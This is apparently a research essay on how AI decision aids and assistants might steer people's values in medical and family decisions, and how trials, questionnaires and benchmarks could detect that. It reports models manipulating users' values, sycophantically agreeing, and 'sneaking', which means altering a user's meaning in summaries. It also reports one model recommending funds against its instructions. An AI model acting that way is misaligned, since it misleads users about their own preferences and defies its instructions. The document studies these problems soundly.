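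The high score for acknowledging preferences is limited evidence that the plans would reflect a real teenager's preferences. GPT-5 wrote the preferences for the test cases and the study coordinator checked them, so they were probably tidier than a real teenager's. A plan can also mention a child's fear of needles without being changed by it. To find out whether preferences affect the plans, the researchers would have to run the same case with different preferences.

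The researchers also showed a demonstration to 34 patients, 27 of them aged 12 to 18. Forty-eight percent said the aid would help them talk with their doctor, and 30% said it might. About two-thirds expected it to make choosing a medicine easier. Some said the questionnaire would jog their memory or prompt them to reflect, and one said it raised something they hadn't "really been actively thinking about". These prompts are useful, but they also mean that the questionnaire's author helps decide which concerns a patient brings to the appointment.

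### Replies that mention preferences

A model may seldom take into account what a patient wants unless a developer instructs it to. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlikely Storyteller*, took 1,000 consultations from a Chinese medical website and had OpenAI's o3-mini answer the patients' questions twice, once with no special instructions and once with a short prompt to use storytelling, empathy, personalization and clarity. A model labeled these answers and the doctors' original replies, and an expert corrected the labels.

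| | Doctors | Model without the prompt | Model with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the patient's preferences into account | 15.0% | 20.6% | 54.2% |
| Linked the patient's feelings to the symptoms | 2.6% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Metaphors, analogies and short stories per reply | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.7 |

The doctors were answering real patients, often in very short consultations, so their low figure may reflect lack of time more than lack of interest. The difference between the two sets of model replies is more informative because a developer can produce it with one paragraph of instructions.

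However, the labels describe the wording of the replies, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how patients would react to them. Prompted replies often contained phrases such as "if you prefer", which allow for a preference without eliciting it. The same prompt added almost four stories or comparisons to each reply, and stories in decision aids can sway people's judgments. The prompt may therefore have made the replies more attentive to preferences and more likely to change them.

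### Tests with simulated patients

Developers can test an aid on thousands of simulated patients before any real patient uses it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used this method to study patients convinced of a wrong diagnosis. The study turned 1,273 questions from a medical exam into consultations in which GPT-4o mini played the patient. In one version, the patient described the case fully and fairly. In the other, the patient believed one of the exam's wrong answers and stressed whatever supported it, although the consultation still included the contrary facts.

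All six models tested did worse when the patient was convinced of a wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from 82% correct to 74%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four answers. Depending on the model, between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers were the one the patient believed, compared with the third expected by chance. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered only 3 to 6 percentage points.

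The researchers got better results when they gave the finished transcript to a second model, o1-mini, which is designed to reason step by step, and had it make the diagnosis. Accuracy with the convinced patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the simulated patients were unusually stubborn, so the losses are probably smaller in current practice.

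The study concerned diagnoses, which an examiner can mark as right or wrong. If an assistant drifts in the same way toward a user's first guess about what she values, no one can detect the drift by checking against a known answer. A second model could check the summary against what the user wrote, but it couldn't fill in a topic that the interview never covered.

How patients write also affects how well a decision aid works. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, tested an aid for choosing an antidepressant in 500 simulated conversations. The aid has to match what a patient writes to standard medical terms. It picked the right term for 82% of the medical facts when the simulated patient wrote like a clinician ("fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily"), but for only 48% when the patient had limited health literacy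 ("my morning pill"). Its recommendations were correspondingly worse for patients with limited health literacy.

The aid collects information about the patient's illness, past antidepressants, current medications and procedures, and then recommends a drug that people with a similar history tended to stay on. It doesn't ask what the patient most wants to avoid, so someone who could tolerate nausea but not weight gain would have to say so herself. If it did ask about values, it might understand fluent patients better on those questions too, and would then give their preferences more weight than the same preferences expressed in vaguer words.

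### What trials have measured

Researchers need a randomized trial that records both people's values and their choices to show that a conversational aid helps them choose in line with those values. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a small pilot that met part of this requirement by randomly assigning some people to receive a chatbot about genetic testing for hereditary cancer. Decisional conflict afterwards averaged 33 out of 100 in the chatbot group and 53 in the comparison group. Knowledge scores rose only slightly, by about half a point out of ten with the chatbot and a third of a point without it.

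The pilot was too small to be conclusive. If the drop in decisional conflict is real, better knowledge doesn't explain it. The chatbot may have helped people weigh what mattered to them, or it may simply have reassured them, and a decisional conflict score can't distinguish the two.

Tools for families have the same gap. *A culturally and linguistically tailored web-based decision aid for dementia care decision-making* reports that the share of Chinese American caregivers who felt clear about the tradeoffs rose from 70% to 97% after they used the website, but the study had no comparison group. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned Hong Kong pilot of a chatbot on end-of-life planning for relatives of nursing home residents. It presents families' reluctance to plan as a barrier to overcome,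 so the chatbot is meant to move them toward planning, much as a counselor using motivational interviewing would.

Recent reviews are cautious. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* finds no basis yet for a general claim that AI improves shared decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* notes that there is stronger evidence of good technical performance than of benefit to patients.

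### Agents that ask and do not advise

Some researchers have removed the recommendation altogether. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent for people facing a big decision, such as whether to move abroad or care for a relative. The person first writes down every thought they have about it. The agent sorts these thoughts into three kinds: internal (feelings and values), external (practical constraints and other people) and experiential (what happened before, to them or to someone they know). It then gives each kind a score:

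score = number of thoughts + number of elaborations on them

Suppose a woman has written three thoughts about her feelings and elaborated on two of them, for a total of 5. She has also written one thought about money without elaborating, for a total of 1, and nothing from experience. The next time the agent opens a new topic, it will ask about experience, using a question the researchers wrote in advance. At other times it asks her to say more about a thought she has barely developed. If she asks for advice, it tells her it can't give any.

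The researchers randomly assigned 128 people to Reflecti-Mate or to a plain version. The plain version used the same language model and was told to ask neutral, non-leading questions that would help people draw on "head, heart, and gut", but it kept no score. People who used the plain version shifted toward analytic language (words about causes, insights and doubts), whatever style they had started with. Those who used Reflecti-Mate used the three styles about equally. Of the Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them combine head, heart and gut, compared with 44% for the plain version.

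Instructing a model to be neutral may not stop it from steering people, since the plain version had such an instruction and still pushed people with very different styles in the same direction. But the evidence is limited to word counts, and the participants didn't have to decide anything. Those who started out using very emotional or intuitive language also used less of it with either agent, perhaps partly because of regression to the mean.

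Reflecti-Mate's design favors neglected topics, on the assumption that they deserve more attention. To test this assumption, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in the follow-up *Why This and Not That?*, had the agent stop whenever it was about to change the topic. It told the user what pattern it had found, such as that she had written mostly about feelings, and asked whether she recognized it, why it might be so, and what she wanted to explore next. In 54.7% of 232 such pauses, the 62 participants chose a different direction from the one the agent would have taken.

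People gave different reasons for patterns that looked the same to the agent. In 28% of the moments, they said they had deliberately concentrated on a topic because it mattered most. Others noticed a habit, named an emotion such as guilt, or could not explain it. An agent that changes the subject without asking treats them all as having overlooked something. Still, when people carried on, they moved away from their dominant topic about three-quarters of the time. Hearing about the pattern may have nudged them, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

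ExtendAI starts from the person's own reasoning and comments on it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, manage an imaginary portfolio. With ExtendAI, they wrote a plan and their reasons for it, and GPT-4o inserted comments about risks or gaps into their text. With a second assistant, RecommendAI, they pressed a button and got a list of funds to buy or sell.

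| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on final decisions | 23% were not in the person's plan | 45% followed the AI's suggestions |
| Average time spent | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

The two percentages for influence aren't strictly comparable, because some people may have dropped part of their plan for their own reasons, and others would have bought a recommended fund anyway. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred, understandably, since ExtendAI took twice as long.

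### Where the comparison with printed aids breaks down

A committee can read all 12 pages of NICE's statin booklet before a patient does and check them against the IPDAS standards. It can also read an assistant's instructions and a sample of its conversations, but neither determines what the next user will see. When Reicherts and colleagues tested their prompt, the model occasionally recommended specific funds even though they had told it not to. Testing with simulated patients enlarges the sample and may reveal problems that a reviewer would not think to look for, such as the antidepressant aid's trouble with plain speech.

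Printed aids also have a fixed list of options. An assistant can add one that suits the person's situation, which helps in family decisions, where the best answer may be an arrangement that no booklet would list. But it can just as easily leave one out, or suggest something that doesn't exist locally. Wang and colleagues call this a "false choice". A family that turns down one plan because the assistant mentioned a nearby day center will have to start again if the center doesn't exist.

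Most decision aids exist because researchers have run trials and can say what happens to 100 people who choose each option. Nobody can provide such figures for taking a job abroad or having a parent move in. An assistant will answer questions about these choices anyway, and people can easily mistake a fluent paragraph about how they usually turn out for evidence. NICE's booklet identifies the side effects for which it has no precise figures, and an assistant could likewise say when it has none.

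Unlike a decision-aid booklet, an assistant with memory might recall from a conversation about work that the user "values independence" and rely on this when she asks about her marriage. Many people will want it to remember. In Desai, Dobes and colleagues (2026), *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, 16 advocates for patients and caregivers discussed AI tools for medical decisions, and their final list of priorities included making full use of a patient's data. But a remembered value works like a pre-ticked box, staying in place until the user notices it and objects. The assistant could show her the old statement with its date and ask whether it applies to her marriage.

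People may also return to an assistant many times, whereas trials of decision aids usually test one reading. Someone who asks about the same worry every evening for a month may be steered slightly differently each time, or the same way every time. A brief shift in values like the one in Rahman's experiment might not fade between daily conversations. Repeated use also has an advantage, because the assistant can ask the same question on a calmer day and show the user both answers.

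### Should her father move in?

Suppose a woman writes that her 82-year-old father lives alone and fell in his kitchen last month, and she asks whether he should move in with her family. He is of sound mind, so the decision is partly his. The table gives invented, untested examples of what an assistant might write at five points in the conversation.

| Move | Steering version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
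| Opening question | "That must be frightening. How worried are you that he'll fall again?" | "What matters to you in this decision? Write whatever comes to mind, including things that pull in opposite directions." |
| Introducing considerations | "Have you thought about falls, missed pills, the stove and nights alone? There's also your privacy." | "You've written mostly about his safety. Is that because it matters most, or are there things we haven't reached, such as your work, his friends or what he wants?" |
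| Asking about trade-offs | "Is your spare room really worth more than his safety?" | "What would you give up at home to make him safer?" And later: "How much risk would you accept so that he could keep his own house?" |
| Summarizing for correction | "So his safety comes first, and you'd like him to move in." | "You're most afraid of him lying on the floor for hours. You also said you might resent losing your evenings. You haven't told me what he wants. What is wrong or missing?" |
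| Giving an opinion on request | "I'd bring him home. You'll never regret it." | "Which way do you lean at the moment?" And after her answer: "I'd try an alarm and daily help at his house first, because you said you need your evenings. If he would rather live with you, I'd reconsider. I've only heard your side." |

Asking a person how worried she is makes worry the topic before she has raised it. An open question lets her choose the topic, and in the GATE experiments, answers to open questions predicted people's later judgments at least as well as descriptions they wrote themselves. Reflecti-Mate goes further and waits until people have nothing left to write. Waiting also leaves a record of what they thought before the assistant suggested anything.

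She will probably leave something out, as people did when they listed their objectives in Bond's study, so the assistant has to raise some considerations itself. The steering version splits safety into four items but lists her privacy as one. Weber and colleagues found that people put more weight on whatever a list spells out in more detail. The better version keeps its suggestions equally brief and asks her what the pattern means, as the agent does in the follow-up by Tarvirdians and colleagues. If she answers that she has already thought about her work and safety matters more, the assistant should not press her further.

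Asking a woman whether a spare room matters more than her father's safety steers her, because few people want to admit that it does. The assistant should still ask about trade-offs, since Howard's patients rated nearly everything 10 out of 10 when the task didn't make them choose. It should ask both how much she would give up to make him safer and how much risk she would accept to let him stay at home, because the starting point can affect the answer, as it did in Sun's apartment experiment. If both amounts are large, she is torn, and the assistant should tell her so instead of averaging the two answers. It should not make up a figure for his risk of falling to help her decide.

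The steering summary drops the word "might", her evenings and her father's opinion. She may not notice, just as people in Zheng's experiment tended to miss flaws in what they had already been asked about. Asking what is wrong makes correction easier, and people do use the chance. In 25 of the 232 moments in the Reflecti-Mate follow-up, users did not recognize the pattern the agent described. Her approval would be only mild evidence that the summary is right, since some people in the month-long chat study accepted explanations that contradicted their earlier answers.

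When a user asks what the assistant would do, refusing to answer is the safest way to avoid influencing them, but it can frustrate them. Ten of the 128 people in the Reflecti-Mate experiment complained that they had wanted advice or that the agent only asked questions. It is better for the assistant to ask which way the user leans before answering, so that they have a view of their own to compare with the advice. The assistant should also base its advice on something the user said, which they can correct or take back. An assurance such as "You'll never regret it" gives the user nothing to check, and the assistant can't know that it's true.

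Timing also matters. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on the ExtendAI study, warns that people find it hard to take in suggestions once they have settled on a plan. The assistant should therefore ask for her leaning rather than a finished plan, and give its opinion before she has cleared out the spare room. She could also ask her father the opening question before telling him what she or the assistant thinks.

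## How to measure whether an assistant steered

Suppose the man with prostate cancer has talked with an assistant and now wants surgery. Even if the assistant steered him, the transcript may contain nothing false, and he may be happy with the conversation. Medical researchers have questionnaires for judging decisions like his, and some have already used them to test chatbots. But an assistant that steers skillfully can score well on all of them, because they mostly measure how ready a patient feels and whether his choice suits him.

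### Four medical measures

The *Decisional Conflict Scale* is the best known. O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, explains how it works. The patient marks the option he prefers and then rates 16 statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The statements cover five topics:

| Topic | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Information | "I know the benefits of each option." |
| Values | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
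| Support | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
| Certainty | "I feel sure about what to choose." |
| Quality of the decision | "My decision shows what is important to me." |

The total score is the average of the 16 ratings multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100. People who score below 25 tend to go ahead with their decision, while those above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure.

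Only one of the 16 statements mentions pressure. If the man strongly disagrees that he is choosing without pressure but strongly agrees with the other 15, his score is 4/16 × 25 = 6.25. A doctor who sees only the total would conclude that he is ready to decide.

The *Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice* is mainly for screening tests. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: eight questions about the test, four ratings of the person's attitude toward it, and a record of whether the person took it. A choice counts as informed if the person knows enough about the test and acts in line with their attitude. For example, someone who knows the facts, dislikes the test and declines it has made an informed choice.

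*Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* used an adapted version with pregnant women in the Netherlands. The women rated the scan on four five-point scales, one of which ran from "frightening" to "not frightening". A total above 14 counted as a positive attitude and a total below 10 as a negative one. A woman who gives ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3 has a total of 15, so having the scan fits her attitude. If she lowered one rating by a point, her total would be 14 and her attitude would no longer count as positive.

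The cutoff for adequate knowledge can determine how many people count as having made an informed choice. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, cite a study with 13 knowledge questions. In that study, 88% of people counted as having made an informed choice when the researchers required 8 correct answers, but only 19% did when they required all 13. Ghanouni and colleagues recommend reporting the answers to each question so that readers can judge which facts matter.

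Researchers can also use a statistical model to check whether treatments match patients' goals. *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 440 women who had been treated for early breast cancer with either a mastectomy, which removes the breast, or a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumor and usually requires radiation. The women rated the importance of several goals from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate each woman's probability of having a mastectomy from her ratings and cancer stage.

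In this model, each extra point for "remove breast for peace of mind" multiplied the odds of a mastectomy by 1.88. Suppose a woman rates this goal 3 and her odds are 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. If she had rated it 9 instead, her odds would be about 44 times as high (1.88⁶), or 4.4 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The researchers counted a treatment as matching if it had the higher probability in the model. By this rule, 89% of the women had a matching treatment. With the same method, Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, found a match for 73% of patients.

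The *Decision Regret Scale* looks back at a decision once its effects are known. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* reproduces its five statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Three are favorable, such as "It was the right decision", and two are unfavorable, such as "The choice did me a lot of harm". To score them, we reverse the ratings of the unfavorable statements, so that 1 becomes 5. We then subtract 1 from each rating, multiply by 25 and take the average. (PhenX's instructions call for a sum and omit the reversal, but that would not give the intended range of 0 to 100.)

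Regret depends partly on luck. A man who chose surgery after a fair discussion may still regret it because he leaks urine.

### When the values move along with the choice

If an assistant changes a person's stated values and choice in the same direction, the two will still match, so values-choice congruence stays high.

In a made-up example, 100 men talk with a fair questioner and 100 similar men talk with an assistant that steers them toward surgery. Before the conversation, half of each group say that avoiding side effects matters most, and the other half say that removing the cancer does. The fair questioner changes nobody's values, but five men in each half choose the treatment that doesn't fit their values. The assistant persuades 30 of the men who were worried about side effects that removing the cancer matters more, and all 100 men in its group then choose the treatment that fits the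 values they now state.

| Out of 100 men | Fair questioner | Steering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Put side effects first before the conversation | 50 | 50 |
| Put side effects first afterward | 50 | 20 |
| Chose surveillance | 50 | 20 |
| Chose in line with the values they stated afterward | 90 | 100 |
| Chose in line with the values they stated before | 90 | 70 |

If researchers asked people about their values only afterward, the steering assistant would rank first, with perfect congruence between values and choices. Comparing those answers with earlier ones shows that people's values changed, but not whether new facts or steering changed them.

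Many studies ask patients about their values long after the diagnosis or decision. The women in the breast cancer survey answered about two and a half years after their diagnosis, and the hip and knee patients about a year after their decision. Sepucha and colleagues warn that the joint patients might have described their goals differently when they were deciding. Someone who has lived with a treatment for a year may have come to value what it gave them.

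Some goals also nearly restate the treatment. Women who had a mastectomy rated "remove breast for peace of mind" 9.3 on average, while women who had a lumpectomy rated it 3.5. About 11% of the women skipped this item, and nearly all of them had a lumpectomy. An item like this predicts treatment very well, but partly because women who rate it are in effect reporting whether they wanted the operation they had.

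Another problem is that the researchers fit the regression to the treatments patients received. Suppose surgeons had talked every woman who disliked radiation into a mastectomy, including some who would have accepted radiation after a fair discussion. The model would predict a mastectomy for these women, and all of them would count as matched.

Congruence can also be high because most people have the same attitude. In *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome*, 217 of 275 women had a positive attitude toward the test and only two had a negative one. The choices of 188 women matched their attitudes, and almost all of these women had a positive attitude and took the test. The results could have looked the same if their clinics had promoted the test to everyone.

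Scoring rules can even reward an assistant for removing honest doubt. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial with hip and knee patients, asked patients a week after the consultation which treatment they preferred and compared the answer with the treatment they received. It counted patients who were unsure as mismatched. If the man with prostate cancer is unsure whether to choose surgery or surveillance, an assistant would improve his score under this rule by pushing him toward either one.

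Low congruence can still be a sign that people misunderstood their options or couldn't get the treatment they wanted. High congruence is weak evidence that an assistant didn't steer, unless someone measured the values independently.

### Why people can't report the influence

Asking people whether the assistant influenced them is unlikely to show whether it steered them. People may feel no different even when their treatment is a poor match for their values. Women in the breast cancer survey were equally confident in their decision whether or not their treatment matched their goals (9.1 out of 10 in both groups). In two colon cancer screening trials reviewed by Witteman and colleagues, a discrete choice exercise affected which test feature people called most important, but not how clear they felt about their values.

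The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall have shown that people may not notice when someone replaces their answer with its opposite. In their best-known experiment, published with colleagues in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter handed them the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other one. People noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time. Even counting those who later said they had noticed something odd, they caught no more than about a quarter.

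Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features found only on the face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate how much they agreed with moral statements on a form on a clipboard. When people turned the page, a hidden patch of glue removed two statements and revealed their opposites underneath, but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that a government should be allowed to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should not. When people discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and about half argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

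The false answers can also change what people believe. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to political questions and asked about the same issues again a week later. People's opinions had moved toward the altered answers, and had moved further if they had been asked to give reasons for those answers.

These experiments relied on deliberate trickery, and participants had little at stake when judging faces. Some may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. A man who told an assistant he wanted surveillance would surely object if its summary said he chose surgery. But he might not notice if it listed "certainty" as his main concern when he had mostly talked about his work. If the assistant asks him why certainty matters so much, he can probably come up with a reason, and giving it may make him believe the summary.

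Developers could use the same method to test how reliably a user's approval of a summary shows that it is accurate. They could recruit participants who agree to a study with some deception, insert one wrong value into each summary, and count how many people correct it. If only 40% do, most mistakes in ordinary summaries probably go uncorrected too. They would have to tell participants about the error before anyone made a real decision.

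### Tests that could detect steering

Better tests don't depend on people noticing the influence, but each has a blind spot:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure values independently before the conversation | Values that change during it | Whether facts, reflection or steering changed them |
| Ask again days or weeks later | Shifts that fade | Steering that lasts |
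| Assign people at random to different questioners | Answers that depend on the wording, order or model | Biases that the questioners share |
| Reverse the frame | Answers that depend on how the assistant describes the facts | Steering through the choice of topics |
| Record real choices | Shifts that affect what people do | Changed values that don't affect this choice |
| Simulate users with known preferences | Assistants that misunderstand or misreport preferences | Any change in a real person |

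The assistant should not take the first measurement of a person's preferences, because biased questions could influence the answers. Measuring preferences before the conversation can also affect the conversation itself, since people may stick to a view they have written down. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of the participants beforehand. If the two halves end up with different preferences, the early questions had an effect.

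People's ratings also change without any steering. Sepucha and colleagues had some of the hip and knee patients rate their goals again after four to six weeks. They measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gives the same rating twice and near 0 if the two ratings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for relieving pain, but only 0.55 for avoiding a long recovery. If ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points across people, one person's two ratings would typically differ by about 1.8 points for pain and 2.8 for recovery. So if a woman's concern about recovery rises from 5 to 7 after she talks with an assistant, that change alone is weak evidence that the assistant steered her.

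The shift in Rahman's thinking-partner experiment was gone by the next task, so a delayed retest would have detected it. But patients kept the answers they gave on Halpern's pre-marked forms, so a retest alone would have missed the forms' effect. Researchers therefore need a comparison group at the later date too.

Simulated users can help detect whether an assistant is just agreeing with the user. A developer can write a profile of a man who would accept surgery only if it prevented at least 10 metastases in 100 men, and have a language model play him. He begins half of the conversations with "I suppose I'd rather have it out" and the other half with "I suppose I could wait." His preferences are the same in both, so the assistant's summary of them should be too. If the summary reports a preference for surgery after the first opening and for surveillance after the second, the assistant is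 following his opening remark. But his preferences stay fixed only because the developer wrote them down. If he changes his mind during a conversation, that shows how the language model plays a patient, and a real patient might react differently.

Real choices are hard to interpret in medicine because a patient's treatment also depends on the doctor, the insurer and the waiting list. Deliberately steering real patients to test the effect would also be unethical. Researchers can compare two assistants with real patients if they have good reason to consider both fair, and use hypothetical decisions to test an assistant they suspect of steering.

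### A trial with two questioners

Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 people to two questioners, 200 to each. Both questioners give the same facts and take the same amount of time, but they ask about concerns in different orders. Afterward, 62% of the first group and 48% of the second choose option A, a gap of 14 percentage points.

To see how much of this could be chance, we calculate the standard error of the gap:

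√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, on either side of the observed gap, so it runs from about 4 to 24 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so the order of the questions probably affected some people's answers. But the effect could be small or very large.

If we take the percentages at face value, at least 14% of people would have answered differently with the other questioner. The true share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At the extreme, 52% would choose A only with the first questioner, 38% only with the second, and 10% would give the same answer to both.

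People often change their answers to the same question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 Americans to choose among four responses to each of more than 100 everyday dilemmas. Five dilemmas appeared twice in the same session, with the responses in a different order, and people gave a different answer the second time in 31% of cases. Such random changes affect both groups in the trial about equally, and the confidence interval already allows for them, so we shouldn't subtract 31 from 14 and conclude that there was no effect.

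Retest variation matters more when researchers interview the same people twice. The following figures are invented:

| Second interview | Switched from A to B | Switched from B to A | Switched in total | Chose A, first and second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questioner | 15% | 15% | 30% | 62%, 62% |
| Different questioner who favors B | 22% | 8% | 30% | 62%, 48% |
| Different questioner who pushes people both ways | 25% | 25% | 50% | 62%, 62% |

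Researchers need to measure both the total number of switches and the share of people choosing A, and they need a group that meets the same questioner twice. If they counted only switches, they would miss the questioner who favors B, because the total is the same as with the original questioner. They would miss the questioner who pushes people both ways if they compared only the share choosing A. An assistant that agrees with people could push them both ways if their opening remarks vary from day to day.

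Small trials can also make questioners look more alike than they are. If 55% of people chose A in both groups of 200, the confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −10 to +10 points. Researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. Recruiting that many people would be expensive for a hospital, but a company whose assistant has millions of users could find enough volunteers.

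### When both questioners have the same bias

Two questioners can also get similar results because they both neglect the same topic. Suppose 62% of people choose surgery after talking with one assistant and 61% after talking with another. If both assistants spent little time on side effects, only 48% might have chosen surgery after talking with a counselor who covered them properly.

Language models are especially likely to share a bias. Huang and colleagues gave their dilemmas to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. Each response represented a value, such as security or tradition, so they could count how often a model favored each value. These counts correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of people. Swapping one model for another is therefore a weak test, even if the models come from different countries.

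A stronger trial would also elicit preferences with methods that are unlikely to share the assistants' mistakes, such as an interview with a trained counselor and a printed values clarification exercise. If these produced the same preferences as the assistants, a shared bias would be less likely but still possible, because patients and professionals who grew up in the same culture may all overlook the same concern.

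Researchers could also add an assistant instructed to favor one option. If people's preferences don't shift toward that option, the trial may be too small or its questions too crude to detect steering, and agreement among the other questioners is weak evidence that they didn't steer.

### What value questionnaires measure

Many of these tests need a measure of people's values, but general questionnaires may not predict what people choose. Huang's participants filled in a 40-statement version of Schwartz's questionnaire before answering the dilemmas (Rahman used a longer version). Huang and colleagues then compared the importance of ten values in the questionnaire with how often people chose responses that represented them. The correlation was 0.41, which they consider evidence of a gap between the values people declare and the values they act on.

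This figure appears to compare the group's average scores on the ten values, rather than each person's questionnaire with that person's choices. With only ten points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The study therefore gives reason for caution, but it doesn't show how well a questionnaire predicts one person's decisions.

A weak correlation also wouldn't mean that people had misreported their values. In one dilemma, a mother learns that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to play on a bouncy castle at his new girlfriend's house. She can insist that he consult her in future, propose a meeting, focus on the fun her son will have, or remind the father of their family traditions. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still think that reminding him would start a pointless argument. The choices were also hypothetical, so they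 are an imperfect record of how people act.

For a medical decision, asking about the outcomes at stake is probably better than asking about general values. "How much would it bother you to leak urine at work?" bears more directly on the patient's choice than a statement about the importance of security. But such questions are also easier to slant. Researchers could use a general questionnaire, a decision-specific one and a choice, and check whether all three shift in the same direction.

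Random errors from an imprecise questionnaire occur in both groups of a randomized comparison, so they usually make a real effect harder to find but don't invalidate the comparison. The questionnaire becomes misleading if the conversation changes how people use the scale. For example, people who have just had a pleasant chat may rate every value higher, as Rahman's participants seem to have done.

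### Benchmarks for manipulation and autonomy

Benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) are quicker than trials with people, which is useful because developers release new models often. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues' *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. Language models write messages from imaginary users and grade the assistants' replies on six measures, including whether the assistant asks clarifying questions, leaves important decisions to the user and avoids manipulating the user's values. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, so an overall score can hide the result most relevant to steering.

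*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, has 660 prompts that test for six manipulative or harmful habits. One is "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a user's text while summarizing or rewriting it. The models did this in 79% of the relevant tests, while sycophancy appeared in 13%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores may no longer apply. Sneaking is still worth testing for in any assistant that writes down a patient's values for a doctor. A summary that changes "I suppose" to "I want" would be an example.

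Both benchmarks grade what the assistant writes and don't measure whether anyone changes their mind. The thinking partners in Rahman's experiment had instructions never to recommend anything, and a grader reading their replies one at a time could easily have passed each one. A grader could also miss a biased order of questions if each question is fair. Developers could use benchmarks to catch obvious manipulation in every new version, then test the versions that pass in randomized trials with people.

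Giving the model a value questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing it on dilemmas. In Huang's study, the models' questionnaire answers had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values they favored in the dilemmas. A model that rates independence highly may still advise a user to do what her family wants.
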